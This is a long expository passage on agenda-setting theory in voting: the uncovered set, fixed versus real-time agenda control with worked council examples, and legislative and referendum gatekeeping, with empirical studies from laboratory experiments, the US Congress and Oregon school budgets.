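That figure is larger than 2 million because Shepsle and Weingast's theorem excludes only the policies that the status quo covers, while the uncovered set also excludes those that any other policy covers. *In Search of the Uncovered Set* (Miller 2007) stresses this distinction. In the three-member council, B's ideal point, (4, 0), is outside the uncovered set because (3.9, 0.05) covers it. But (1, 1) does not cover it, so B can reach it when (1, 1) is the status quo. If the status quo is poor, then, a small uncovered set does not guarantee that the setter is weak.

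In Miller's computer simulations of groups with more than about 15 members and varied opinions, the boundary of the uncovered set generally lay between $2r$ and $2.5r$ from the centre. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, had already shown that some uncovered policies may be impossible to reach, and found the exact conditions for a policy to be the outcome under the amendment procedure.

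### Tests in the laboratory and in parliaments

Researchers could do little to test the uncovered set until they could find its boundary. McKelvey had suggested checking every point on a fine grid, but this was impractical in 1986. William Bianco, Itai Sened and their co-authors did it in the 2000s on ordinary desktop computers. For each point $x$ on a grid, their program finds every $y$ that beats $x$, then every $z$ that beats $y$. If all of those $z$ also beat $x$, then $y$ covers $x$ and the program discards $x$. The program starts with a coarse grid to locate the set roughly, then repeats the search on a finer one.

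Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017) review the results, mostly from their own group, in *The uncovered set and its applications*. They first went back to Fiorina and Plott's experiments in which every policy could be beaten by another. Of the 15 outcomes, 12 lay inside the uncovered set and another was very close to it. None of the 16 theories Fiorina and Plott considered predicted the outcomes as well.

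The group then ran 103 sessions of its own. Five-member committees exchanged anonymous messages by computer, while 35-member committees voted on paper with little or no communication. The experimenters used two arrangements of ideal points for each committee size. They counted an outcome as a near miss if it was within one grid unit of the set.

| Committee | Sessions | Outcomes inside the set | Inside or a near miss |
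|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, first arrangement | 28 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 members, second arrangement | 28 | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 25 | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 22 | 45.5% | 59.1% |

Overall, 65 of the 103 outcomes (63%) were inside the uncovered set, or 78 (76%) counting near misses. The second row is better evidence that the theory has predictive power than the perfect score in the first. The uncovered set took up about 64% of the Pareto set in the first row, but only 18% in the second, where it still contained 61% of the outcomes. In the large committees, however, most outcomes fell outside the set. Bianco and colleagues conclude that policy choices "are constrained to" the uncovered set, which seems too strong for these figures. They better fit a tendency towards the set.

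The group has also studied three debates in the US Senate. In the 1974 debate on renewing federal aid to schools, the Democratic leadership proposed a bill that was liberal on both spending and the busing of pupils to integrate schools. A series of amendments moved the bill into the Senate's uncovered set. The final policy lay outside the uncovered set calculated for the Democrats alone, which counts against the idea that the majority party dictated the result. But the researchers had to choose the two dimensions and estimate the positions of the senators and bills, so this test is less direct than the experiments.

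Bianco and colleagues studied how an electoral reform changed the size of the uncovered set in Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Before the reform took effect in 1996, the Labor Party's position was a Condorcet winner, so the set was a single point. The reform gave voters a separate ballot for prime minister, smaller parties gained seats, and the set grew, although voters' opinions had hardly changed. The researchers blame the larger set for making the Knesset so dysfunctional that it repealed the reform. Their review doesn't compare the set with the policies the Knesset adopted, so the case illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

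None of these experiments tested Shepsle and Weingast's theorem. In the group's own sessions, proposers were chosen at random, members could discuss each proposal, and a majority decided when to stop. Miller notes that several kinds of open competition, including elections between two candidates, also appear to lead into the uncovered set. The experiments are evidence for that broader claim, but they don't show what someone with sole control of a fixed agenda could achieve.

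### Other kinds of agenda

Shepsle and Weingast's limit holds for the amendment procedure. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, objected that many real agendas, notably in the US Congress, have a different form. They used counterexamples to show that the earlier results don't carry over to these agendas. They also found that the setter has more influence when she can use any agenda that common parliamentary practice allows, even if everyone votes strategically.

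Horan gives an example of such an agenda from Congress. When two amendments to a bill conflict, the chamber votes on the first and considers the second only if the first fails. It then chooses between the resulting bill and the existing law.

The form of the agenda can greatly affect how much foresight limits outcomes. Horan reports that when voters look ahead, the successive procedure leads only to outcomes in the top cycle. In a policy space without a Condorcet winner, the top cycle includes every policy, so this result does not rule out any outcome.

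Suppose A, B and C use this procedure for the same five policies. The setter lists them in reverse order, and the council must accept or reject each in turn. If it rejects the first four, (1, 1) stays in force.

| Vote | Proposal | Final policy if it fails | Votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6.7, 6.7) | (−2.8, −2.8) | B and C |
| 2 | (−2.8, −2.8) | (2.9, −2.8) | A and C |
| 3 | (2.9, −2.8) | (2.9, 2.9) | A and B |
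| 4 | (2.9, 2.9) | (1, 1) | B and C |

Members who reason backwards from the last row see that rejecting (6.7, 6.7) would lead to (−2.8, −2.8), which B and C like even less. They accept (6.7, 6.7) in the first vote, and the council never reaches the other proposals. All three members would have preferred to keep (1, 1), but foresight makes them give it up. If they had voted sincerely, supporting a proposal only when they preferred it to everything left on the list, they would have rejected the first three proposals and adopted (2.9, 2.9).

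### What the members have to know

Under the amendment procedure, foresight protects members only if they know the agenda and can predict one another's votes. In the original four-vote example, C rejects (2.9, 2.9) because he knows that A would help B replace it with (2.9, −2.8). But A only slightly prefers (2.9, −2.8), which is 0.07 million closer to her ideal point.

Suppose C wrongly believes that A wants 0.1 million more for parks. He would then expect her to defend (2.9, 2.9) in the second vote and expect it to survive the remaining votes. So he votes for it, and it passes with B's support. A and B then replace it with (2.9, −2.8), which becomes the final policy. The setter doesn't get the council to (6.7, 6.7), but C's small error leaves C slightly worse off than sincere voting would have, with a squared distance of 54.65 instead of 52.18.

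The same thing happens if C doesn't know that a second vote is coming. Members can demand to see the full agenda before they vote, but a published agenda protects them only if the setter has to keep to it. Ali and colleagues show that a setter who can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote may escape the limit, even when members look ahead and know one another's preferences.

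## Agenda setters who adapt each proposal to the last vote

Shepsle and Weingast's setter has to fix her agenda before the first vote, but many chairs choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. Ali and colleagues call this real-time agenda control and prove that it often gives the setter her ideal point, even when every member looks ahead.

It wasn't obvious beforehand that this freedom would help the setter, because she can fit each proposal to the policy then in force but can no longer make binding threats. When B set a fixed agenda for the council of A, B and C, he won A's vote for his own ideal point by scheduling a plan that A liked even less as the next proposal. If B could change the agenda after the first vote, A would have to consider whether B would actually propose that plan.

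### The four policies again

The game has a fixed number of rounds. In each round the setter, who has no vote, proposes a policy, and an odd number of members choose between it and the current default. The winner becomes the next default, and the winner of the last round takes effect. Nobody can make binding promises about later rounds. Each member works out which final policy would follow from each result and votes as if her vote would decide the round.

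In the earlier example with four policies, police is the status quo, and the members and the setter rank the options as follows.

| Person | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Police | Guards | Roads | Tax cut |
| Member 2 | Roads | Tax cut | Police | Guards |
| Member 3 | Tax cut | Police | Guards | Roads |
| Setter | Guards | Roads | Tax cut | Police |

The setter's power depends on how members vote and on whether she has to fix her agenda.

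| Members | Agenda | Proposals in order | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote sincerely | Fixed | Tax cut, roads, guards | Guards |
| Look ahead | Fixed | Roads, tax cut | Roads |
| Look ahead | Real time, three rounds | Tax cut, roads, guards | Guards |

The first two rows repeat earlier results. In the third, the members lose the protection that foresight gave them under a fixed agenda.

We can see why by starting with the last round, when the setter will propose her favourite among the policies that beat the default, and it will pass. If police is still the default, only the tax cut can beat it, so the council ends up with the tax cut. If the tax cut is the default, she proposes roads, and if roads is the default, she proposes guards. Working backwards from there gives the final policy for each default and number of rounds left.

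| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Tax cut | Roads | Guards |
| Tax cut | Roads | Guards | Guards |
| Roads | Guards | Guards | Guards |
| Guards | Guards | Guards | Guards |

In the first of three rounds, the setter proposes the tax cut. If it passes, the council will finish with guards. If it fails, police will be the default with two rounds left, and the council will finish with roads. Members 1 and 3 prefer guards to roads, so they vote for the tax cut, although it is member 1's last choice. In the second round, the setter proposes roads. If roads passes, the council will finish with guards, and if it fails, the council will finish with roads. Member 3 therefore votes to replace the tax cut, his first choice, with roads, his last choice. In the third round, he and member 1 vote for guards.

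All three members prefer police, which they had at the start, to guards. They never get to choose between the two, though, because police would lose in the last round. They could agree to reject every proposal, but members 2 and 3 would both want to break that agreement in the final vote, when the setter offers them the tax cut.

The setter can skip the intermediate steps. If she proposes guards in the first round, members 1 and 3 will accept it, because rejecting it would lead to roads. The council would then vote 2–1 to replace a policy with one that every member likes less.

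### Why a majority passes each proposal

Ali and colleagues build the proof on the setter's favourite improvement. For any policy $x$, let $\phi(x)$ be the policy she likes best among $x$ and all the policies that beat $x$ in a majority vote. In the example, $\phi$ maps police to the tax cut, the tax cut to roads, roads to guards, and guards to itself. Let $\phi^T(x)$ be the result of applying $\phi$ to $x$ a total of $T$ times.

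Suppose that the list of policies is finite and that nobody is indifferent between two of them. Then with $T$ rounds left and $x$ as the default, the final policy is $\phi^T(x)$. The proof is by induction. With one round left, the setter proposes $\phi(x)$ and it passes. Now suppose that the claim holds for $T-1$ rounds. If members reject the current proposal, they will finish with

$$\omega = \phi^{T-1}(x).$$

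If voters accept a proposal $y$, the final outcome will be $\phi^{T-1}(y)$. A majority will accept $y$ if that outcome beats $\omega$, so the setter can do no better than $\phi(\omega)$, which is $\phi^T(x)$. She can get that outcome by proposing $\phi(x)$, since $T-1$ further improvements will take it to $\phi^T(x)$.

She can therefore act in every round as if it were the last. She would make the same proposals if members voted sincerely, but the majority passing them could change from one vote to the next, because sincere members compare each proposal with the current default. Members who look ahead compare the same two final policies in every vote, so the same majority supports her throughout, as members 1 and 3 did.

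Each improvement moves the policy up the setter's own ranking until she can't improve on it. Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if every policy except her favourite has an alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer, so she can get stuck only at her favourite. Their main theorem for a finite list of $m$ policies is that, with at least $m-1$ rounds, the setter gets her favourite in every equilibrium and from every status quo if and only if the problem is manipulable.

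In a continuous policy space, the result is approximate. Given enough rounds, the setter can get as close to her maximum payoff as she likes. To prove this, Ali and colleagues either replace the space with a fine grid or assume that voters who are indifferent between two final policies always break that tie the same way.

The theorem also implies that the amendment and successive procedures lead to the same final policy when the setter makes proposals in real time. With a fixed agenda and members who look ahead, she could get (6.7, 6.7) under the successive procedure but not under the amendment procedure. In real time, she can reach the final policy one improvement at a time under the amendment procedure. Under the successive procedure, the first accepted proposal ends the debate, so she can propose that policy directly. The outcomes can differ if the rules allow some policies only as final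 motions and others only as provisional ones.

### When the setter needs a promise

Manipulability fails if there is a Condorcet winner other than the setter's favourite, because no alternative beats it. The setter may still get her favourite with a fixed agenda, and in that case the freedom to adapt hurts her.

Suppose member 1 now ranks roads first, followed by police, guards and the tax cut, and member 2 ranks roads first, followed by guards, the tax cut and police. Member 3's ranking hasn't changed. Roads is now a Condorcet winner, but the setter can leave it out by fixing the agenda as guards followed by the tax cut. If the council rejects guards, the tax cut will beat police. Members 1 and 2 prefer guards to the tax cut, so they accept guards.

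If she can choose again after the first vote, the threat isn't believable. With police still in force, she would do better to propose roads, which would pass and which she prefers to the tax cut. Members 1 and 2 know this, so they reject guards and wait for roads. Extra rounds don't help her, because no policy she prefers to roads can beat roads.

For a short list of policies, the sets of preferences that satisfy manipulability make up a positive share of all possible sets, but not all of them. In a policy space, whether manipulability holds depends heavily on the number of issues.

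### One issue, two issues and three

With a single issue, the setter can't win a majority for any change she prefers if the current policy lies between her ideal point and the median voter's. If the median council member wants 6 million for parks, the setter wants 9 million and the current budget is 7 million, she can't raise it. Any increase takes the budget further from what the median member and everyone below him want.

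Two issues give an agenda setter more room than one, but she can still get stuck. Suppose a city manager with no vote sets the agenda for three voters, A, B and C, whose ideal changes to the police and parks budgets are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), in millions. She wants (10, 0). From the status quo of (1, 1), the best proposal she can pass is about (2.94, 2.83), which B and C support. From there, the best is about (4.07, 0), which A and B support. No majority will then support a proposal closer to (10, 0).

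She then gets stuck. Any plan closer to (10, 0) than (4.07, 0) is further from both A's ideal point and B's, because all three ideal points lie on one line, with (4.07, 0) between B's and hers. However many rounds she has, she ends up with about 4.07 million more for police instead of the 10 million she wanted. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a setter can get stuck in the same way in two dimensions whenever her ideal point lies outside the convex hull of the voters' ideal points, which for three voters is the triangle between them. If her ideal point lies inside that triangle, two issues are enough to make a three-member council manipulable.

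Now suppose she adds the library budget. The default is no change, which is what she wants. B and C also want no change, but A wants 3 million more. The table continues from the dead end. Each plan lists the changes for police, parks and libraries, and the other columns give squared distances from each person's ideal point.

| Plan | A | B | C | Setter | Votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.07, 0, 0) | 25.56 | 0.00 | 32.56 | 35.16 | |
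| (4.4, 1, 1) | 24.36 | 2.16 | 29.36 | 33.36 | A and C |
| (4.5, 0, 1) | 24.25 | 1.25 | 37.25 | 31.25 | A and B |
| (4.6, 0, 0) | 30.16 | 0.36 | 37.16 | 29.16 | B and C |

The first proposal wins the votes of A and C by adding a little money for libraries and parks. The next two remove that money, and by the end the police budget has risen by about half a million. The setter might not choose these exact proposals, but she and a majority prefer each one to the plan before it, so she can now improve on (4.07, 0, 0). If A had also wanted no change to libraries, adding the issue wouldn't have helped. The setter needs a third issue on which the members disagree, even if she wants no change on it herself.

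Ali and colleagues prove that this works under very general conditions. If voters prefer nearer policies in three or more dimensions, the problem is manipulable when no four ideal points, including the setter's, lie in one plane. With more than three dimensions, this must hold for every choice of three dimensions. Ideal points drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy the condition with probability one.

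### The geometry behind the third issue

The proof for three dimensions has two steps, both shown in the library example. Let $x$ be any policy other than the setter's ideal point, and let $D$ be its distance from that point. Consider the plane through $x$ perpendicular to the line from $x$ to her ideal point. In the example, this plane is the set of plans with 4.07 million more for police. A small step of length $\varepsilon$ from $x$ within the plane raises the squared distance to her ideal point by only $\varepsilon^2$.

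Some such step wins a majority. To find it, drop a perpendicular from each voter's ideal point to the plane and mark where it lands. A voter gains from any small enough step at less than a right angle to the direction of her mark. No line through $x$ in the plane can contain more than two marks, because three voters' ideal points would then lie in one plane with the setter's. For a similar reason, at most one mark lies at $x$.

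Draw a line through $x$ and some other voter's mark. If there are $n$ voters, at least $n-2$ marks lie off the line, and since $n$ is odd, at least $(n-1)/2$ must lie on the same side. Step away from the line towards that side, leaning very slightly towards the chosen voter's mark. The voters on that side gain, and so does the chosen voter, and together they form a majority.

The second step is a move of length $\varepsilon^2/D$ straight towards the setter's ideal point. The total change in her squared distance is then

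$$\varepsilon^2 - 2D\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2}{D} + \frac{\varepsilon^4}{D^2} = -\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^4}{D^2},$$

which is negative when $\varepsilon$ is small. The majority's gains from the first step are proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the second step costs them at most something proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, they still come out ahead. So does the setter, and $x$ is not a dead end.

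In two dimensions the plane becomes a line, so the setter can move along it in only two directions. If one voter's mark lies at $x$ and the others split evenly, neither direction has a majority. With a third dimension, the setter can move from $x$ in any direction within the plane.

The theorem holds even if the members nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something far outside the range of their wishes. With a fixed agenda, by contrast, McKelvey's bound keeps the outcome near the middle of such a group. Each policy along the path $\phi$ traces beats the one before it in a sincere vote, so the yolk still limits how far out each round can take the policy. If the members nearly agree, the setter may therefore need more rounds than a real meeting allows.

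### Dividing money in three rounds

The setter needs far fewer rounds when the council is dividing something. Suppose a 12 million grant currently goes to three members' districts, and the setter wants all of it for her own project. She needs only two votes, so in each round she can take everything from one member without making the other two worse off.

| Stage | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Setter |
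|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Members who look ahead can see that if they reject the first proposal, the setter will still have two rounds, in which she can leave members 1 and 2 with nothing. Those two expect nothing however they vote, so they have no reason to vote against her.

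A larger council doesn't hold out for longer. With 101 members she can strip 50 in the first round, 50 in the second and the last one in the third. If a proposal needs $q$ votes out of $n$, where $q$ is less than $n$, she can strip $n-q$ members in each round, so she needs at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{n-q} \right\rceil$$

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three rounds for any threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds. A nine-member council that required eight votes would hold out for nine. If every member has a veto, the argument fails.

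Ali and colleagues call such cases distribution problems. Whenever the setter isn't getting her maximum, either the policy is wasteful enough that everyone could gain, or the setter can take a benefit from one member and spread it among all the others, herself included. Distribution problems are therefore always manipulable. Many ordinary decisions become distribution problems once the setter can attach payments to them. If a council is choosing where to put a bus depot, a setter who can also offer compensation to each district can get the site she wants. The possibility of payment gives her this power, even though in equilibrium the members receive nothing at the end.

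This also means the outcome can be wasteful. In a version with public projects, the setter can choose every project that benefits anyone, collect the benefits and put all the costs on the members. She then has no reason to drop a project that costs more than it is worth.

The three-round result seems less robust than the spatial one, because it depends on how members vote when they expect nothing either way. Ali and colleagues construct an equilibrium for three voters who break such ties in the setter's favour only in the last two rounds. The setter then never gets the last member's share, however many rounds there are. She can't buy the extra vote with a small payment in an early round, because the members know that she would take it back later. Ali and colleagues exclude this behaviour by assuming that a voter breaks the same tie in the same way in every round. That is reasonable, but people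 who expect nothing either way may vote out of spite.

### The power of a deadline

In all these examples, the setter's power depends on the talks having a last round, in which she can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The threat of that offer shapes every earlier vote. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong in 2011, and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann in 2014, studied a single setter who can revise the policy indefinitely.

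Ali and colleagues apply Anesi and Seidmann's rules to the council with four policies. The talks end only when the setter proposes the policy already in force or the members reject a proposal. If guards is in force, the setter is content and ends the talks. If roads is in force, she proposes guards and it passes, so roads can never last. Members 2 and 3 both prefer the tax cut to guards and know that roads would lead to guards, so once the tax cut is in force, they will reject roads as well as guards.

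Starting from police, the setter can then get only the tax cut, the same as with a single round. With exactly two rounds she would have got roads, and with three or more she would have got guards. If the tax cut had been the status quo, she would have got roads with a single round but would gain nothing from open-ended talks. For any finite list of policies with strict preferences, Ali and colleagues prove that an extra round never hurts the setter, but having no limit is never better for her than a single round.

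*Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, an earlier draft by Diermeier and Fong (2008), describes what restrains the setter when money is at stake. A majority of the members without proposal power have a reason to protect one another's benefits, because this secures their own bargaining positions later. In the grant example, member 3 might let the setter take away member 2's grant if she could make no further proposals. But if she can always make another, member 3 does better to defend member 2, because once members 1 and 2 both have nothing, the setter can buy their votes cheaply to take away member 3's grant.

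Which model fits depends on whether the decision has a deadline. A budget for 2024 has to be settled before 2024 begins, and each vote takes time, so the number of rounds is limited. Members don't have to know that limit from the start. In a distribution problem, it is enough that everyone learns of the deadline with three rounds to go. A rule that a council can reopen at any time seems closer to the open-ended model. But Ali and colleagues point out that such a rule also sets policy for particular future dates, and the policy for each date can be seen as a separate decision with its own deadline.

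A setter without a natural deadline has a reason to invent one. Ali and colleagues suggest that she might create a sense of crisis, or tie her proposal to something that has a deadline, such as raising a government's debt ceiling.

### What everyone has to know

The theorem also demands a lot of the setter and the members. One assumption, which Ali, Bernheim and colleagues state in slides also titled *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, is that everyone knows everyone's preferences. The setter needs this knowledge to find her favourite improvement. The members need it too, since member 1 votes for her last choice in the first round only because she can predict the next two votes.

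Everybody also has to look ahead. The setter gets her favourite when all members vote sincerely and when all of them look ahead, but Ali and colleagues suspect that the result for a mixed group depends on the mixture. The council with four policies supports this. Suppose one member votes sincerely while the other two look ahead, everyone knows this, and the setter has at least three rounds, starting from police.

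| Member who votes sincerely | Final policy |
|---|---|
| Member 1 | Tax cut |
| Member 2 | Guards |
| Member 3 | Roads |

Member 1 protects the council best by refusing to vote for the tax cut over police, whatever might follow. This refusal and the other members' foresight stop the setter from starting her sequence before the last round. Member 3 votes for the tax cut over police and then never votes to give it up. To replace it with roads, the setter needs members 1 and 2, and member 2 agrees only in the last round, when it's too late for the setter to go on to guards. Member 2's vote makes no difference, because the other two already form the majority the setter needs. So a member who always votes for what she prefers at the moment can do more for the group than one who thinks ahead.

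Agranov and Tergiman's laboratory experiments on repeated bargaining, in which people can form coalitions and build reputations, give another reason for caution. Standard theories, which assume that players look ahead and ignore past behaviour, predicted some aspects of the results when proposal power was assigned at random, but failed when it depended on the participants' own choices. This suggests that people who expect to meet again may punish a setter or reward an ally in ways that backward induction leaves out. The experiments don't test the theorem directly, since its setter keeps her position whatever happens.

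The setter also has to be the only person who can propose. In the earlier paper *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo studied distributive decisions in which different people take turns proposing. They found that under a variety of conditions the last proposer is effectively a dictator. In such a game, a setter who controls every round but the last may gain very little.

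Members might also protect themselves by voting as a bloc, which Ali and colleagues leave for future work. In the four-policy example, if members 1 and 3 made a binding pact to reject every proposal, police would stay in force, which both prefer to guards. But member 3 would have to reject his favourite policy, the tax cut, in the final round, so the pact would need a way to hold him to it.

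## Gatekeeping by committees and by AI filters

An agenda setter who adapts her proposals can pass almost anything when a decision covers three issues, but on a single issue the median voter limits what she can pass. Someone who can keep proposals from reaching a vote has power even on a single issue. Political scientists call this power gatekeeping, or negative agenda control, and it requires neither a majority cycle nor a series of votes. Legislative committees are the usual example, because in many chambers a bill goes to a committee before the full membership (the floor) can vote on it.

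### A committee that blocks bills

In 1983 Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay published a model of a committee that anticipates what the floor will do to its bills. Suppose a chamber is setting one budget, in millions. The floor's median member wants 50, and the committee, treated as one person, wants 70. Everyone prefers budgets nearer their own ideal point. If the committee releases a bill, any member can propose an amendment, and the floor settles on 50 whatever the bill said, because 50 beats every other budget. If the committee blocks the bill, the status quo $q$ stays in force.

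Her choice is therefore between $q$ and 50. Since 50 is 20 away from what she wants, she blocks the bill whenever

$$|q - 70| < 20, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 50 < q < 90 .$$

More generally, if the floor median is $m$ and the gatekeeper's ideal point $g$ is above it, she protects every status quo between $m$ and $2g - m$, a range twice as wide as the distance between $m$ and $g$. A gatekeeper who wanted 55 would protect only the budgets between 50 and 60.

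| Status quo | Her distance from it | Her distance from 50 | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 20 | Releases the bill |
| 60 | 10 | 20 | Blocks it |
| 80 | 10 | 20 | Blocks it |
| 95 | 25 | 20 | Releases it |

The outcome in the third row is wasteful, because both the gatekeeper and the median member would prefer 70 to 80. But the gatekeeper can't release a bill for 70 without the floor amending it to 50. If she had a veto over the final text instead of a gate, the floor could pass 61. She would accept that, since it is 9 away from her ideal point and 80 is 10 away, and the median member would gain much more. The same holds for every status quo between 70 and 90. When the status quo is between 50 and 70, the two want to move it in opposite directions, so a veto would protect it just as a gate does.

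A gatekeeper also needs to know much less than McKelvey's agenda setter did. Knowing the status quo and the floor's median is enough, whether or not members look ahead when they vote.

### One offer, yes or no

A gatekeeper gains more if the floor can't amend what she releases. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who puts a single budget to a referendum. If the voters reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law takes effect. The model assumes that the official wants the largest budget she can get, as a school superintendent might if she believes that schools need more money.

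Suppose the fallback is $q$ and she proposes a larger budget $p$. A voter who judges budgets by distance prefers $p$ if her ideal point is above the midpoint, $(p+q)/2$. The proposal can therefore pass as long as the median voter's ideal point $m$ is no lower than that midpoint, if voters who are indifferent vote yes. For any fallback below $m$, the largest budget that passes is

$$p^* = 2m - q .$$

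If the median voter wants 100 and the fallback is 60, the setter gets 140. If the fallback is 0, she gets 200. If the fallback is already 100 or more, no increase can pass. A setter who wanted only 120 would propose 120 whether the fallback was 60 or 0.

So cutting the fallback by 60 raises the final budget by 60. The median voter ends up as far from her ideal point as the fallback would have left her, so the setter keeps all the benefit of avoiding the fallback. With a fallback of 0, the median voter would prefer any budget between 0 and 200 to the one she votes for. In the earlier parks example, the setter got 9 million from a council with a median of 6 million and a status quo of 1 million, but she could have had almost 11 million.

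Romer and Rosenthal's proof that a worse fallback helps the setter requires only single-peaked preferences, so voters need not rank options by distance from their ideal points. If a voter prefers $p$ to a smaller fallback $q$, her ideal point must be above $q$. She likes any fallback below $q$ even less, so she still votes for $p$. Lowering the fallback therefore never reduces support for $p$. If preferences aren't symmetric, though, the deciding voter may not be the one with the median ideal point.

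The same reasoning applies to a public works department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, and if the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a sum they all think is too high. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the condition of the old one.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that zero-base budgeting, which is meant to restrain public spending by making programmes justify their whole budget from nothing, can instead strengthen an agency if legislators would never let its budget fall to zero. They also concluded that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, because voters then face a less severe fallback if they reject a proposal.

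### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon provided a good test. Each school district could raise a certain amount without a vote, but needed its voters' approval every year to spend more. The amount depended on a base dating from 1916 and grew by 6% a year, so it had little to do with what schools cost in the 1970s, and school officials had no control over it. In many districts the amount was zero. If voters got the median voter's preferred budget, the amount should have made no difference to spending.

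Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, examined 111 school districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a fallback budget of about $211 per student to keep its schools open if voters rejected its proposal. Districts with fallbacks just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, after adjusting for income, the cost to taxpayers and the number of students per household. The threat of closure was real, since failed votes had closed some districts' schools for months.

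The formula $2m - q$ was less accurate above the threshold, where a 10% higher fallback was associated with a nearly 2% higher proposal. The formula predicts a lower proposal. Ladha and colleagues had not predicted a direction, because a setter who doesn't know who will vote faces a harder problem than the one in the basic model.

Setters made mistakes. With perfect information they would never have lost a vote, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first. Asking for $50 too much per student reduced the estimated yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%. The setters learned surprisingly little from defeat. Of the 42, 16 proposed the same budget again and three asked for slightly more. All 42 eventually passed a budget, 25 of them on the second attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters voted as a shutdown came closer.

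Voters' ignorance also helped the setters. State grants averaged $229 per student and formed part of the fallback, but people voted almost as if the grants didn't exist. If they had taken the grants into account, nearly every district would have been above the $211 threshold. A setter can therefore threaten voters with a bad fallback even when the actual fallback is tolerable, as long as the voters don't know that it's tolerable.

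Districts with a low base in 1916 may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) avoids much of this problem by studying a change in the rule. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon gave districts a "safety net", which set the fallback at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran and colleagues find that the safety net sharply limited the setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

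The size of a district may also matter. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts in New York State in 1975–76. Large districts behaved more like the setter in the model, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

### The majority party as gatekeeper

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the majority party controls which bills reach the floor of the US House of Representatives. Its leaders and committee chairs block bills that most of the party opposes, even when a majority of the whole House would vote for them.

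Blocked bills leave no votes to count, so Cox and McCubbins look at the bills that get through. They say a bill "rolls" a party if it passes even though most of the party's members vote against it. They found that bills seldom roll the House majority party but roll the minority far more often.

Denzau and Mackay's model shows why this isn't enough to establish a gate, though it looks like good evidence of one. Suppose the floor median is 50, the majority party's median is 70 and the minority party's is 20. Members consider 100 bills, whose status quos are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and amend every bill to 50. A bill rolls a party if the party's median is closer to the status quo than to 50. The majority party is therefore rolled on bills with status quos between 50 and 90, which are exactly the bills it would block if it could.

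| | Bills that pass | Share that roll the majority party | Share that roll the minority party |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 40% | 50% |
| Majority party controls the gate | 60 | 0% | 83% |

Even without a gate, the majority party does better than the minority because its median member is closer to the floor median, so a low roll rate could come partly from members' preferences. Comparing the same legislature with and without a gate is a better test of the gate's effect.

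Cox, Thad Kousser and McCubbins made that comparison in 2010, using two American state legislatures where the agenda powers changed while the membership stayed much the same. According to *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins* on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes that warns readers not to rely on it, the majority party was rolled less often, and the minority more often, when the majority had the agenda powers. The table shows the same pattern. But according to the notes, the minority did badly even where the majority had lost those powers, so something other than gatekeeping must explain much of its weakness.

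Keith Krehbiel, the best-known critic of this theory, doubts that a party can block a bill that most of the chamber wants. In the example, whenever the status quo is above 50, more than half of the members want to lower it, and they have enough votes to take the bill away from the gatekeeper or change the rule that gave her the power. If they leave her in place, perhaps they don't object much to what she does. Krehbiel explains most deadlock by the preferences of individual members and by rules such as the president's veto.

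The objection is strong in principle, but House members rarely use the procedure they already have for taking a bill from a committee. One explanation, from Shepsle and Weingast's *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987), is that a committee's power comes mainly from what happens after the floor vote, when negotiators from the two chambers settle the differences between their versions of a bill. A floor majority that forces a bill out can still lose its amendments at that stage. Members of the majority party may also hesitate to side with the opposition against their own leaders over one bill.

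Some of a gatekeeper's influence may go unrecorded. Carpenter cites Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's 1962 argument that people also exercise power when they confine public debate to issues that don't threaten them. A member who expects the committee to block her bill may not write it, and a researcher who counted only blocked bills would then underestimate the committee's power.

### Limited time works like a gate

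When a group has more proposals than it has time for, whoever schedules them can act as a gatekeeper without any right to refuse a proposal. *Auctioning off the Agenda* (Čopič and Katz, 2012) models a scheduler who must fill a fixed number of places on the floor's timetable.

In their simplest example, the agenda has one place. The defence committee wants to invade a rogue state, and the health committee wants to pay for health care for the poor. Each would rather do nothing than adopt the other's plan. The scheduler likes doing nothing best, then the invasion, then the health plan. If both committees propose their own plans, she will choose the invasion. The health committee expects this, so it proposes no change, and the scheduler picks that. She gets her favourite outcome without refusing anybody. A lottery for the place would have led to either the invasion or the health plan.

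In Čopič and Katz's wider model, committees compete for places on the agenda, which pulls their proposals towards what the scheduler wants. This can be useful when the committees are extreme and the scheduler is moderate, because she makes the outcome more moderate, but the group then depends on having chosen the right scheduler.

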